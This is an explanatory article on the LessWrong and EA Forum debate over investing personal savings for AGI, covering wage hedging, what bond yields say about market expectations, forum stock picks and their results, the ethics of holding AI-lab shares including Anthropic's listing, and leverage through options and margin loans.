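# Personal investing for AGI: the debate on LessWrong and the EA Forum

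## How an AGI hedge is meant to work, and whether markets already expect AGI

Personal investing for AGI means arranging one's savings around the expectation that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, will arrive within one's lifetime. Most of the public debate about it has taken place on two forums with overlapping readers, LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong covers reasoning and the risks of AI. The EA Forum is for discussing effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many users of both have short "timelines", their term for estimates of how many years remain until AGI.

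The LessWrong user John_Maxwell raised the subject of investing for AGI in 2020. The 2021 thread *We need a standard set of community advice* lamented that so few readers had made money on bitcoin, though the community had heard about it early, and called for default advice before the same thing happened with AGI. In January 2023 three economists argued on the EA Forum that bond prices showed investors were not expecting AGI, and replies followed on both forums. In 2025 the economist Caleb Maresca presented a model on the EA Forum in which households start saving differently years before AGI exists.

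### The hedge

A hedge is an asset that should gain value when its owner would otherwise lose money. For most people of working age, AGI puts future pay at risk. If an AI system can do a job for less than the wage, the employer has a reason to use it. Demand for the worker and the worker's pay then fall, and the money that used to go to wages goes to the companies that own the AI systems and the chips they run on. A worker who already holds shares in those companies gets part of it back through dividends or a higher share price. Because the shares would gain when pay falls, they can be worth holding even for someone who thinks AGI is unlikely, much as fire insurance is worth buying for a house that will probably never burn.

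The right hedge depends on what a person stands to lose. One commenter in the 2021 thread pointed out that many LessWrong readers had already staked their careers and hopes on AGI, and suggested they look for investments that would do well if AGI never arrived.

For anyone whose savings are small relative to their pay, the hedge softens the loss of a salary but does not come close to covering it. For example, a worker who earns $60,000 a year would need $1.5 million to replace the whole salary, under the common rule of thumb that a retiree can spend 4% of savings annually. If the worker has $100,000 and puts all of it into AI shares, the shares must grow 15-fold, which takes a return of about 31% a year over ten years. If only $20,000 goes into AI shares and the other $80,000 stays flat, the $20,000 must grow 71-fold to $1.42 million, which takes about 53% a year over the same period. A fivefold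 gain on the $20,000 would leave the worker with $180,000, enough to spend $7,200 a year, or 12% of the old salary.

How much a share can rise when AGI arrives also depends on how far its price already reflects the chance of AGI. Suppose, ignoring interest and risk, that a chipmaker's share will be worth $200 if AGI comes and $10 if it does not. If investors give AGI a 5% chance, the fair price is $19.50, and a holder's money grows about tenfold if AGI comes. If they give it a 50% chance, the fair price is $105, and the holder's money not quite doubles.

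The efficient market hypothesis (EMH) is the claim that prices already reflect public information, so nobody can reliably beat the market. If the EMH holds, the share in the example is still a hedge at either price, but its average return, adjusted for risk, is no better than that of an index fund, which holds a whole market or sector, usually weighted by company size. A buyer who expects to beat the index must think that other investors have the odds wrong. For example, someone who puts the chance of AGI at 20% would value the $19.50 share at $48.

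The poster who started the 2021 thread thought the odds were wrong, because AGI sounds like a fairy tale to the average hedge fund manager and the few who believe in it fear ridicule from their clients. A commenter who invests in shares professionally agreed that the market does not look far ahead, but advised ignoring AGI unless it is less than ten years off, since everything else about a company will set its share price until investors take AGI seriously. Another reader answered that if "everything else" is as unpredictable for AI shares as for an index, buying AI shares sacrifices only diversification. That is fair as long as AI shares are not overpriced to begin with. Nobody in the thread had a way to measure what investors as a whole believed.

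### What interest rates ought to show

*AGI and the EMH*, the January 2023 post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, proposed judging whether markets expect AGI by the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) on government borrowing over 30 to 50 years. Investors can see this rate directly because several governments sell bonds whose payments rise with prices. The American ones are called TIPS.

The argument starts from why people save. Someone who expects to be vastly richer in twenty years has little reason to save now and might prefer to borrow, while someone who expects humanity to be extinct by then has no reason to save for that date. In both cases fewer people are willing to lend, so borrowers must offer higher interest. Transformative AI (TAI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did) should therefore push long-term real interest rates up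 whether it goes well or kills everyone.

The standard formula for this is the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and δ is the yearly rate at which people discount the future. θ is how strongly they want to keep consumption even over time, which sets how much less an extra dollar matters to them once they are richer. With δ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% a year, the three economists' threshold for explosive growth driven by AI, gives 31%. A yearly chance of extinction adds to δ, so a 2% annual risk with ordinary growth would raise the rate from 3% to about 5%.

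Actual rates were far lower. The American 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% over 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In the autumn of 2021, Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either TAI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years or the bond market has made an enormous mistake, worth at least $1 trillion in US Treasury bonds alone. If the market is wrong, anyone who recognises the mistake can borrow cheaply or bet on rising rates. They took the EMH as a reasonable starting point, which favours long timelines, but offered the argument as one model to weigh among several. The appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) makes a similar inference and adds that rates would also rise because a world preparing for AGI would need huge sums for semiconductors and electricity.

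The 31% figure assumes that everyone is certain, and uncertainty lowers it a great deal. Suppose growth runs at 2% for twenty years and then at 30% for ten. With the same values of δ and θ, the 30-year real rate should be about 12% if all investors are sure of this. If they give it a 50% chance and otherwise expect 2% throughout, the rate falls to about 5.1%, and at a 20% chance it falls to 3.7%. Savings are worth most in the future where growth stays ordinary, so that future has the most influence on the price. Low rates are therefore strong evidence against investors being confident of AGI, but rather weak evidence against their giving it a 20% chance.

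The later academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), tested the link between growth and interest rates using survey forecasts from up to 89 countries. In data from inflation-linked bonds, each extra percentage point of expected consumption growth was associated with a 10-year real rate about 0.65 points higher. In comparisons of changes over time, the average effect was nearer half a point, which would turn the 31% into about 16%. Expected growth explained only a small part of the movement in rates, and no country in modern data has grown at close to 30%, so the figure for an AI explosion is an extrapolation. For extinction risk, the paper had to rely on evidence about individuals. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college, which fits the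 idea that people who expect shorter lives invest less in the future.

The same paper gives four reasons for not using share prices to gauge whether markets expect AGI, and these reasons also matter for the hedge. Shares are worth nothing if AI kills everyone. The companies that build AGI may not keep the profits, because they have promised to give them away or because a government seizes them. The winning company may be private, so ordinary investors cannot buy its shares. And if growth raises interest rates, investors will discount future profits more heavily, which can lower share prices even as profits rise.

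### The replies

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the bond market had not priced in AGI, but he didn't think this was informative, because hardly anyone had considered the idea and nobody with enough money had considered and rejected it. Traders at firms like Jane Street may know the arguments well, but their trades close long before AGI would matter. He noted that American shares kept rising until 20 February 2020, when the pandemic was already under way. He also thought that betting on rising rates was a poor trade even for people who expect AGI. He estimated that it would return perhaps 10% under favourable assumptions, and that a portfolio of companies that stand to gain from AI would do better. If believers have something better to buy, bond prices won't reflect their beliefs, and the supposed $1 trillion opportunity doesn't prove that anyone would have tried to profit from it.

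An EA Forum post went further and claimed that interest rates could stay low even if the best-informed investors were certain that TAI was coming. The author assumed for argument's sake that money loses its value once TAI arrives, because its owner is then either dead or very rich. A bet that pays off the day after TAI arrives is therefore worthless to whoever holds it on the last day, so nobody should buy it the day before that, and so on back to the present. An investor who sees TAI coming can only spend more, and no single fortune is big enough to shift the world's supply of savings. Tens of millions of people would have to save less. On this view, interest rates reflect the expectations of well-off households in America and Europe more than the judgement of experts.

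The argument depends heavily on its premise, as the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out in a comment. Investors with short timelines do bet on them, he wrote, and had already made a lot of money in Nvidia, DeepMind and OpenAI. They buy shares because the returns are better than on a bet about interest rates, and because they think property may still matter after AGI. Share prices can also rise with expectations well before AGI arrives, so holders can sell in time. The post's author agreed and added a note that the premise was unrealistic. Shulman nonetheless thought that Chow and colleagues had described the market correctly. From talking to investors and reading their statements, he judged that most money, especially in bonds, belongs to people who do not expect AGI soon.

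So the critics and the economists largely agreed on what investors believed in 2023. They disagreed about whether anyone should defer to those beliefs, which depends on whether bond investors had looked at the evidence. The critics' reading is encouraging for a buyer of AI shares, because if investors have not yet thought about AGI, share prices can still rise when they do.

### Real yields in 2026

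Long real rates have risen since. In a Mercatus Center interview at the end of March, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the American 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years. It was around 3% in August, according to Reuters' *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, and about 2.95% on 24 September, according to Kotok's *The Scott Bessent Trade* (2026). The 10-year real rate has climbed nearly as high and was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

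Anyone who bet on rising rates in January 2023 got the direction right, but AI may not have been the reason rates rose. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) showed that the rise in 10-year yields since late February was mostly a rise in real rates, so fear of inflation does not account for it. Reuters tied the increase to heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments. *AI financing needs do not override cyclical drivers of yield* (2026), from the investment firm PIMCO, instead attributed most of the rise up to late May to changed expectations about interest rates, and said the full effect of AI borrowing was still to come. Borrowing to build data centres also differs from the mechanism in the 2023 post. It raises rates through demand for loans, and it requires only that companies expect good profits.

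The level of real yields is more informative than their rise. With δ at 1% and θ at 1, the Ramsey rule gives a real rate of 3% for 2% growth and no risk of extinction. By that standard, today's yield is about normal and the 1.6% of 2022 was unusually low. In March, Halperin still saw no strong sign that markets expected 30% growth within the next 20 or 30 years. He added that a rise to 5% growth, which would be astounding by recent standards, would be hard to detect in interest rates.

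### Whether AGI would raise rates in the first place

Other critics question whether expecting AGI would raise interest rates or lower them. Nicholas Decker, in a passage posted on Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), noted that growth brings better goods as well as more of them. If a dollar in 2045 buys things that no money can buy now, people may want to save more for 2045, which would lower rates. Chow and colleagues concede this point for AI that goes well, though extinction risk would still push rates up. An EA Forum commenter judged that an extra dollar has historically become less valuable as people get richer, and that new goods have slowed this decline but not reversed it. Longer life is the most obvious possible exception to that pattern.

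The economist James Miller made a simpler objection on LessWrong. A firm that expects AI to make its planned factory obsolete in five years will not borrow to build it, so demand for loans falls. In 2026, however, borrowing has risen, at least among the companies building AI.

Maresca has argued both sides of whether transformative AI would raise interest rates. In Maresca (2025), households that expect it race to accumulate wealth beforehand, because the benefits will go to those who own capital, and this drives rates up well before any breakthrough. In his 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The gains go to shareholders, while people who live on wages and keep their savings in safe bonds expect to be poorer, so they save more and accept less interest.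 Chow and colleagues had considered inequality in 2023 and thought it would only dampen the rise in rates, since the newly rich have the most money and their wish to spend early would set the rate. The two sides disagree about whose saving sets the price of a safe bond, and neither has settled the question with data.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) comes closest to testing whether markets expect AGI. It tracks US government bond yields around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The drop was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their predicted date for AGI earlier. Real yields on inflation-protected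 Treasury bonds (TIPS) also fell. The result holds when any single release is excluded, but with so few events, excluding two or three can make it statistically insignificant.

If the finding holds, bond investors do react to AI news, which counts against Mowshowitz's view that investors have barely noticed. But their reaction is the opposite of what the 2023 post predicts for faster progress. In the simplest version of that model, the reaction implies that each release either cut expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi find those numbers surprisingly large and offer other explanations, including Maresca's. Another is that AI makes the rich richer and the rich save more. A third is that faster growth would make US government debt safer, though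 the price of insurance against a US default did not move as that explanation requires.

Maresca's version matters most to the worker with $100,000. In his model, the extra annual return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%, so shareholders take the gains while a saver in bonds earns almost nothing. The hedge is meant to cover that loss. Andrews and Farboodi also looked at Nvidia's share price around the same releases and found that, apart from brief stretches early on, it moved much as it did around randomly chosen dates.

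## Which shares the forums recommended, and how they did

The earliest lists on the forums included very little Nvidia. In 2020, around the time OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, a LessWrong user asked how to profit from AI progress and suggested a sample portfolio of three funds: 40% in one covering most large American tech companies, 40% in smaller American tech companies and 20% in Chinese ones. The user mentioned Nvidia only in passing, as a share that had already risen a lot.

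One user who did something similar posted their portfolio weights. ARKQ, a robotics fund, made up 27%, and a second robotics fund 9%. Microsoft and Amazon made up 9% each, Alphabet (Google's parent company) 8%, Facebook 7%, and the Chinese companies Tencent and Baidu 6% each. IBM made up 4% and Nvidia 2%, though both robotics funds also owned some Nvidia. At a 2% weight, a tenfold rise in Nvidia's share price would add only 18% to the portfolio's value.

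*Investment idea* (2020), a LessWrong post, argued that if AI models stay expensive to train and cheap to run, the profits should go to the few companies that can afford the training and to their suppliers. The post's portfolio was 40% Facebook, Amazon, Apple and Google, 20% AI-themed funds, and 10% each in cloud computing (mostly Microsoft), graphics-chip makers (Nvidia, AMD and Intel), other chip companies and Chinese tech. The author also gave some weight to "shamanic" leaders, whose vision attracts capital, and so preferred Amazon to Microsoft. Many of the shares were at record highs, and the author admitted that a real AI boom would feel much like a bubble to people living through it.

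A commenter there suggested a simpler plan of buying Nvidia. The commenter argued that GPT-3 had shown computing power was probably the key to transformative AI, that chip start-ups could not compete with Nvidia, and that Google had no interest in selling its own chips. The big tech companies already had other businesses, the commenter added, and AI might not add much to their revenue.

The investor who started the 2021 thread calling for standard advice had put about $10,000 into Google, Microsoft and Facebook. They divided the money by the number of papers each company had published over two years at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, as a rough guide to which would build AGI first. A commenter pointed out that the first company to build AGI might not enrich its shareholders, because its employees might keep the AGI for themselves or another company might learn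 from it and make the money. The investor conceded the point but still expected Google to beat an index fund if AGI came. Counting papers also leaves out suppliers such as Nvidia, which can profit whichever company builds AGI first.

Peter McCluskey's post *Investing for a World Transformed by AI*, written before most of the 2023 rally, covered companies further down the supply chain. His chip holdings included Samsung, several small equipment and materials companies, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. He also owned solar manufacturers and builders of power lines, and planned to buy more Google and a little Amazon and Microsoft once their prices stopped falling.

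### The 2023 dialogue

McCluskey's list came up again in November 2023 in *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI*, a LessWrong dialogue. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, wanted a portfolio that would do well if AGI became a bigger deal, and asked three people for help: Mowshowitz, who had once traded at Jane Street; Noah Kreutter, who had about four years' experience in quantitative finance; and Will Eden, a biotech investor with a background in economics.

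Eden preferred index funds because nobody can know which companies will capture the value. An index fund weighted by company size holds more of the winners as they grow, while the losers shrink towards zero. It may also come to include some private companies, if listed companies buy them. Eden thought the gains might go to several thousand companies instead of one giant, and doubted that an ordinary investor with 15 hours to spare could beat the index.

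Habryka found this too cautious. He thought he disagreed with the market about AI, and buying the index meant deferring to it as much as possible. He wanted 20% to 40% of his money in a more concentrated bet, and could accept losing nearly all of that money in half of possible futures if the bet paid off well in the rest.

Kreutter suggested starting with six shares: TSMC (the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips), Microsoft, Google, Amazon, ASML and Nvidia. Mowshowitz was also happy to buy shares in individual companies, and thought that 5% or even 10% in Google was reasonable for a 28-year-old. An index fund would own the same companies, so modest mistakes in how much of each to hold would cost little. He called Nvidia cheap but avoided TSMC because of the geopolitical risk around Taiwan, even if the price already allowed for it. Kreutter thought there was no good substitute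 for TSMC and held it almost entirely through options, which limit the loss.

Habryka ended with a plan that the other three considered sane. About half would go into broad index funds and 20% into a fund focused on tech or AI. Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft, Google, ASML and Amazon would get 3% to 5% each, and options would get 2% to 5%. These add up to between 90% and 105%, so the plan was rough. It differs from the earlier lists mainly in putting so much into index funds.

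| List | Broad index funds | Tech, AI or robotics funds | Big tech shares | Chip shares | Chinese tech | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics-heavy portfolio, 2020 | – | 36% | 38% | 5% | 12% | 9% |
| *Investment idea*, 2020 | – | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% (mostly Microsoft) |
| Split by conference papers, 2021 | – | – | 100% | – | – | – |
| Habryka's plan, 2023 | 50% | 20% | 9–15% | 9–15% | – | 2–5% (options) |

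### How the picks did

In late 2024 a commenter calculated that Kreutter's six shares, weighted by company size, had returned about 60% a year, far more than the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. IRBO, the AI fund that Eden had looked up during the dialogue, returned only 12% in 2024, while a general American tech fund returned 34%. None of IRBO's holdings exceeded 2% of the fund, and the largest included MicroStrategy, a software company best known for owning bitcoin.

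Another commenter, who had worked at a hedge fund, replied that a high return may only mean the buyer took more risk. A fairer test is the Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above the risk-free rate by volatility (the size of the swings in value). The six shares scored 2.0, the level at which the commenter's old fund would consider a trade. IRBO scored below 1.

Adjusting for risk cuts the six shares' lead over the S&P 500 from about 35 percentage points to about 13. With a risk-free rate of 5%, the shares' 60% return and Sharpe ratio of 2.0 imply volatility of about 27%. An index that returned 25% with volatility of 13%, roughly the S&P 500's figures for 2024, would have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.5. An investor who borrowed at 5% to hold slightly more than twice their own money in that index would have had the same volatility as the shares and earned about 47%. One year is also too short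 to measure skill. A Sharpe ratio calculated from a single year has a standard error of about 1, so 2.0 and 1.5 are statistically indistinguishable.

A later commenter rated chip companies (TSMC, Nvidia and ASML) the best of the dialogue's recommendations, big tech acceptable, and betting against long-term bonds the worst. Mowshowitz had warned that the bond bet could fail because interest rates might drop for a few years before rising. He avoided TSMC and so missed one of the best picks, though that doesn't make the decision a mistake, since a war over Taiwan could have happened.

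The six-share test stops in 2024, but Eden's index funds can be tracked to the present. When the dialogue appeared on 6 November 2023, the S&P 500 closed at 4,366 and the more tech-heavy Nasdaq Composite at 13,519. On 1 December 2026 they closed at 7,404 and 24,800, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Before dividends, the S&P 500 gained 70%, or about 19% a year, and the Nasdaq gained 83%, or about 22% a year. Someone who ignored the dialogue's stock tips and bought an index fund did very well. AI shares sold off in November, however, and on 4 December the S&P 500 fell 1.4% and the Nasdaq 2.3%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026).

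All of these results come from the same surge in spending on AI, so the success of Kreutter's six companies is closer to one correct prediction than to six. Their success also does not show that the market had underestimated AGI, because the shares would have risen even if investors had underestimated only chatbots and data centres. The lists were meant for a future in which AI takes over most paid work, which has not happened yet.

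Choosing which threads to check also makes the forums' record look better than it is. Habryka tried to avoid this bias by following every upvoted stock tip on LessWrong in a virtual portfolio. After a few months, a bet against the truck maker Nikola had roughly quadrupled and made up more than 60% of the total. He then did not check the portfolio for two months, and the options behind the bet expired worthless because the website did not exercise them automatically. This made the portfolio a poor test of the tips.

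Even people who were right about AI could miss the biggest winner. One reader of the dialogue posted an AI portfolio of 21 companies, with 15% in Microsoft, 6% in Intel and nothing in Nvidia. It was still up a great deal. This supports Eden's argument about winners, but it also suggests that a buyer who spread money across the AI supply chain did not need to find the best share.

### Do AI shares track AI progress?

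A hedge has to gain in the right circumstances, so a share with a high return isn't necessarily a good hedge. Michael Dickens examined this on the EA Forum in 2022 for donors who fund AI safety. These donors might want more money if AI advances quickly, because AI safety would then be more urgent. Mission hedging means investing to have more money in scenarios where one's cause needs it most.

Dickens estimated that a simple portfolio of AI shares would have a correlation of at most 0.3 with AI progress. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, and at 0.3, AI progress would account for only 9% of the variation in the portfolio's returns. Dickens based the estimate partly on data from 66 other industries between 1973 and 2013. The average correlation between an industry's revenue growth and its share returns was 0.21, which fell to 0.04 after subtracting the movement of the whole market. Dickens also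 compared chip shares with improvement on AI benchmarks from 2008 to 2021 and found a correlation of 0.17, against 0.15 for the S&P 500. Measures based on the size of AI models gave higher correlations, up to 0.52 for chip shares, but the S&P 500's correlation on that measure was 0.50.

So chip shares were barely a better hedge than the index. Dickens concluded that most donors would do better with a diversified portfolio and some borrowing, and he was 70% confident that AI safety donors should not mission hedge with their next dollar. He treated the belief that AI shares will beat the market as a separate reason to buy them. A donor may hold that belief without needing a hedge, but much of the forum discussion had treated the two reasons as one.

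The estimate has obvious weaknesses, some of which Dickens pointed out. It relies on about a dozen years of data that end before ChatGPT, and benchmark scores may be a poor measure of how close AGI is. They also matter less to a worker than whether employers are replacing people. A share's price could be unrelated to benchmarks for years and still jump when AI starts to take over jobs. But Andrews and Farboodi found that Nvidia's shares mostly moved no differently around major model releases, which gives little reason to expect a close link between share prices and AI progress in the short run.

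### Whether to own them at all

Many forum users think AGI could kill everyone, which makes it awkward to own shares in the companies building it. In March 2023 Mowshowitz proposed not investing in any AI company that might be short of funds, because the money would speed up its work. He considered Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft acceptable because they had so much cash that a small shareholder made no difference, but he excluded Facebook. An EA Forum user replied that the whole tech sector had recently been laying off staff, which suggested that its cash was limited.

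Buying an existing share sends the money to the previous owner, not the company. Any indirect help to the company depends on the share price. James Miller argued on LessWrong that selling AI shares on ethical grounds achieves little, because other investors buy them as soon as they look cheap. Dickens cited one analysis that found divestment fairly effective and another that found a positive but negligible effect.

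In the dialogue, one participant pointed out that tech companies also pay staff in shares. Some issue several per cent of their stock to employees each year, so a higher price lets them hire more people for the same number of shares. Mowshowitz answered that the richest companies would pay whatever they needed to, and that any one investor's effect was minimal. Kreutter agreed in the case of a 28-year-old tech worker but thought a billionaire should consider the harm. A small investor's effect does seem minimal, and avoiding AI shares altogether would also mean giving up ordinary index funds, since by one LessWrong user's count Microsoft, Google and Nvidia already made up more than 10% of the S&P 500.

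Habryka worried more about how owning the shares affects people's judgement. Someone with a large holding in Google or Nvidia loses money if governments slow AI down, and may find it harder to think clearly about whether governments should do so. He had urged friends at AI companies to get rid of their stock for this reason. He was also considering a fund to buy shares from safety researchers, so that they could blow the whistle without ruining themselves financially. Mowshowitz did not worry about his own judgement, because his shares were small compared with everything else he had at stake.

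### Anthropic, before and after its listing

These objections are stronger for a young private company, where early investors supply both money and credibility. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime LessWrong writer, turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, which valued it at $1 billion. Dai did not want to signal that another AI lab was a good idea or that its leaders were careful enough about safety, and suspected that Anthropic had invited people from the two communities partly to gain such endorsements. Dai also wanted to avoid becoming biased in the company's favour. The investment came without voting rights, so it would not have given Dai any say over safety.

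One commenter thought Dai could have invested in Anthropic and criticised it publicly, since one small investor would not have changed its prospects. Another disagreed, arguing that much of Anthropic's early talent had joined because safety-minded people seemed to approve of it, and that investors who criticise a start-up tend to lose their place in later funding rounds.

Asked in 2025 about missing a 350-fold gain, Dai had no regrets. Dai thought the profits might not have helped, because it was hard to find people to fund who would end up doing more good than harm. Dai also objected to a proposal for wide public investment in AGI companies, because it would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors who Dai thought had made the world more dangerous.

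Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, did invest in that round. He accepted that the criticism was fair and said that the risk of signalling approval had given him pause. But he argued that Anthropic would have found the money elsewhere. He also said that his policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on safety, because his giving grows with his wealth and is needed most if AI advances quickly. This is mission hedging, with a stake in an AI company instead of the chip shares that Dickens tested.

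Tallinn and Dai disagree more about whether donations reduce the danger from AGI than about investing. If donations reliably reduce it, the benefits of Tallinn's policy can outweigh the harm of helping a lab to start. If they often backfire, as Dai fears, the profits do not make up for that harm. Tallinn also conceded that his policy would work badly if AGI came very soon, because he could not easily sell shares in private companies.

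In the 2023 dialogue, ordinary investors complained instead that they could not buy Anthropic or OpenAI at all. That changed for Anthropic on 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq under the ticker ANT. Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that the offering price of $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78, valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors.

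CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the shares opened at $111.50 and called the offering the largest initial public offering in history. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that they closed the day just above $97, 17% over the offer price, on a day when American indexes hit seven-month lows. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the offering had totaled 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion at the offer price.

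Mowshowitz's test separates buying Anthropic shares in the offering, which gave the company new money, from buying them on the exchange, which pays another shareholder. The objection about staff pay applies to both.

By the time of the listing, Anthropic's value had already risen 1,500-fold since the first round, so it was late to hope for the gains that Dai passed up. Early investors gained less than 1,500-fold because the company issued new shares along the way. The worker from the earlier example, who needs $20,000 in AI shares to grow 71-fold to replace a salary, would need Anthropic to be worth about $106 trillion, close to what the whole world produces in a year.

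## Options, borrowing and the risk of ruin

The worker in the earlier examples would need a 71-fold return, which no large company's shares are likely to deliver. Leverage, meaning exposure larger than one's own money, multiplies the gains on a small stake. It appeals especially to people who expect AGI and think the market does not, because they see a favourable bet but have little money to put on it. But leverage also multiplies losses, and an investor who loses the whole stake gains nothing if AGI arrives a year later.

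### Cheap loans in 2020

A May 2020 LessWrong thread that was not about AI discussed cheap borrowing in detail. Wei Dai started the thread, *Tips/tricks/notes on optimizing investments*, to share ways of getting more out of a portfolio. Dai no longer believed the efficient market hypothesis, but missed how believing it lets an investor buy an index fund and stop thinking. Dai had also realised that investors can cheaply hold more than 100% of their money in shares, or bet against them, and found that having more choices brought more anxiety and more room for regret. One reader coped by aiming only to be roughly right.

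The cheapest loans in the thread came from box spreads. A box spread is a set of four options on the same index, with the same expiry date, that pays a fixed amount wherever the index ends up. For example, a borrower sells a call and buys a put at 3,000, which together commit them to selling the index at 3,000. They also buy a call and sell a put at 4,000, which commit them to buying it at 4,000. They will lose 1,000 points at expiry, or $100,000 at $100 a point. In return, other traders pay them slightly less than that today. If they receive $98,500 and the options expire in three years, they have borrowed at about 0.5% a year.

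Dai was borrowing at 0.5% to 0.55% when insured bank deposits paid 1.25% to 1.3%. An investor could borrow against their shares, deposit the cash and keep the difference. Dai wondered why financial columnists weren't publicizing this and why the tip had no upvotes. One reader answered that a stranger offering "box spread financing" would sound like a scammer.

Another reader worked out what the trade would earn on their parents' savings. Their broker required $125,000 and three years' experience trading options. With slightly worse interest rates than Dai's, and 40% of the money left in the brokerage account as a cushion, the gain came to about 0.39% a year. On $125,000 that is less than $500, and tax would take over half of it. The reader decided this did not justify a couple of weeks of work and the risk of a mistake. Dai replied that an investor only has to learn the method once and can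 then use it for decades.

The trade also had risks that Dai's first description left out. If the options allow early exercise, another trader can exercise one of them and leave the borrower with an unintended bet on the index. A broker can demand more collateral when markets are volatile, and may sell one part of the box to get it. Dai separately warned that markets close at weekends, so a leveraged investor cannot always sell before prices have fallen too far.

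In 2020, borrowing to buy shares cost almost nothing, which mattered more to someone betting on AGI than the profit on deposits. By late 2023, when the forums were seriously discussing AI shares, short-term rates were about 5%.

### Call options

A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date, and the buyer can lose only what the option cost. In the 2023 dialogue *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI*, Noah Kreutter recommended calls with several years until expiry as a partial substitute for shares.

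Suppose a share costs $100. With interest rates at 5% and volatility at 31% (the figure Kreutter mentioned for TSMC), the standard pricing formula values a two-year option to buy it for $100 at about $22. An investor with $100 could buy the option and keep $78 in cash. If the share triples, the option is worth $200 and the investor has $278, nearly as much as someone who bought the share. If the share falls to $25, the investor still has the $78. In exchange for this protection, the investor loses the $22 if the share ends where it began.

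Kreutter liked that call options limit the buyer's loss to the price paid, with no lender able to claim the buyer's other assets. That price includes the cost of borrowing, so the buyer locks in an interest rate, whereas a broker could raise the rate on a loan. He also thought option sellers were underestimating how much share prices would move. Larger swings make a call more valuable, because its owner gains more from a bigger rise but can't lose more than the price paid. If AI makes extreme outcomes more likely, good or bad, calls could be too cheap even when shares are not.

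One commenter objected that options are usually too expensive, because sellers charge extra for bearing the risk of large swings, and preferred to buy shares with borrowed money. Another cited evidence from 2013 that long-dated calls lose a lot of money on average when they are far out of the money, with the fixed price well above the current market price. The usual explanation is that gamblers bid up the price of these calls.

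Those are the options that could give the worker a 71-fold gain. On the same assumptions, a two-year right to buy the $100 share at $200 costs about $2.40. For the option to return 71 times that, the share must reach about $370 within two years. If the share ends below $200, the worker loses all the money spent on the option. The 2013 evidence predates the AI boom, so calls on AI shares could be an exception. But a buyer needs a reason to think that sellers, who also follow AI news, have underpriced them.

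Options also expire, which is a problem for anyone unsure when AGI will come. One LessWrong user wanted calls that would last until the late 2030s, found that the longest ran for about 39 months, and bought ordinary shares instead. Covering a decade with two-year options means buying five in a row and paying a premium for each.

Options are also awkward to trade. Zvi Mowshowitz warned in the dialogue about the wide gap between buying and selling prices, and about how easily a beginner can buy 10 or 100 times as much as intended. S&P 500 calls with more than five years to run rarely trade, and one owner advised buyers to raise their offer slowly until somebody sells. Oliver Habryka, whose virtual options had expired unused, planned to start with a small amount and see whether he could avoid disaster for two years.

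### Margin loans

A broker's margin loan is simpler to arrange, but the borrower can lose more than they put in. Will Eden, the most cautious of the dialogue's advisers, imagined AI trading programs causing a sudden 75% crash. An investor who had put $100 of their own money and $100 of borrowed money into shares would then have $50 of shares and owe $100. Selling everything would leave them $50 in debt.

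The table compares four ways to use $100, ignoring interest on the cash and on the loan.

| Use of $100 | Share ends at $300 | Share ends at $100 | Share ends at $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One share | $300 | $100 | $25 |
| One $22 call and $78 in cash | $278 | $78 | $78 |
| All $100 in $22 calls | $909 | $0 | $0 |
| Two shares, with $100 borrowed | $500 | $100 | −$50 |

The last row assumes that the broker waits. In practice, a broker makes a margin call, a demand for more collateral, well before the investor's own money runs out. If the investor cannot pay, the broker sells the shares, and when prices are moving fast it may sell without asking first. The investor then misses any recovery. Nvidia lost more than half its value in 2018 and again in 2022. Anyone who had bought it with half borrowed money just before either fall would have lost their whole stake and missed the later boom.

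Eden also pointed out that margin loans charge short-term interest rates. If AGI pushed those rates to 50%, an investor who had borrowed to double their exposure would owe interest equal to half their own money each year. He thought leverage worked well only in "relatively normal" states of the world, which is a problem for someone using it to bet on AGI.

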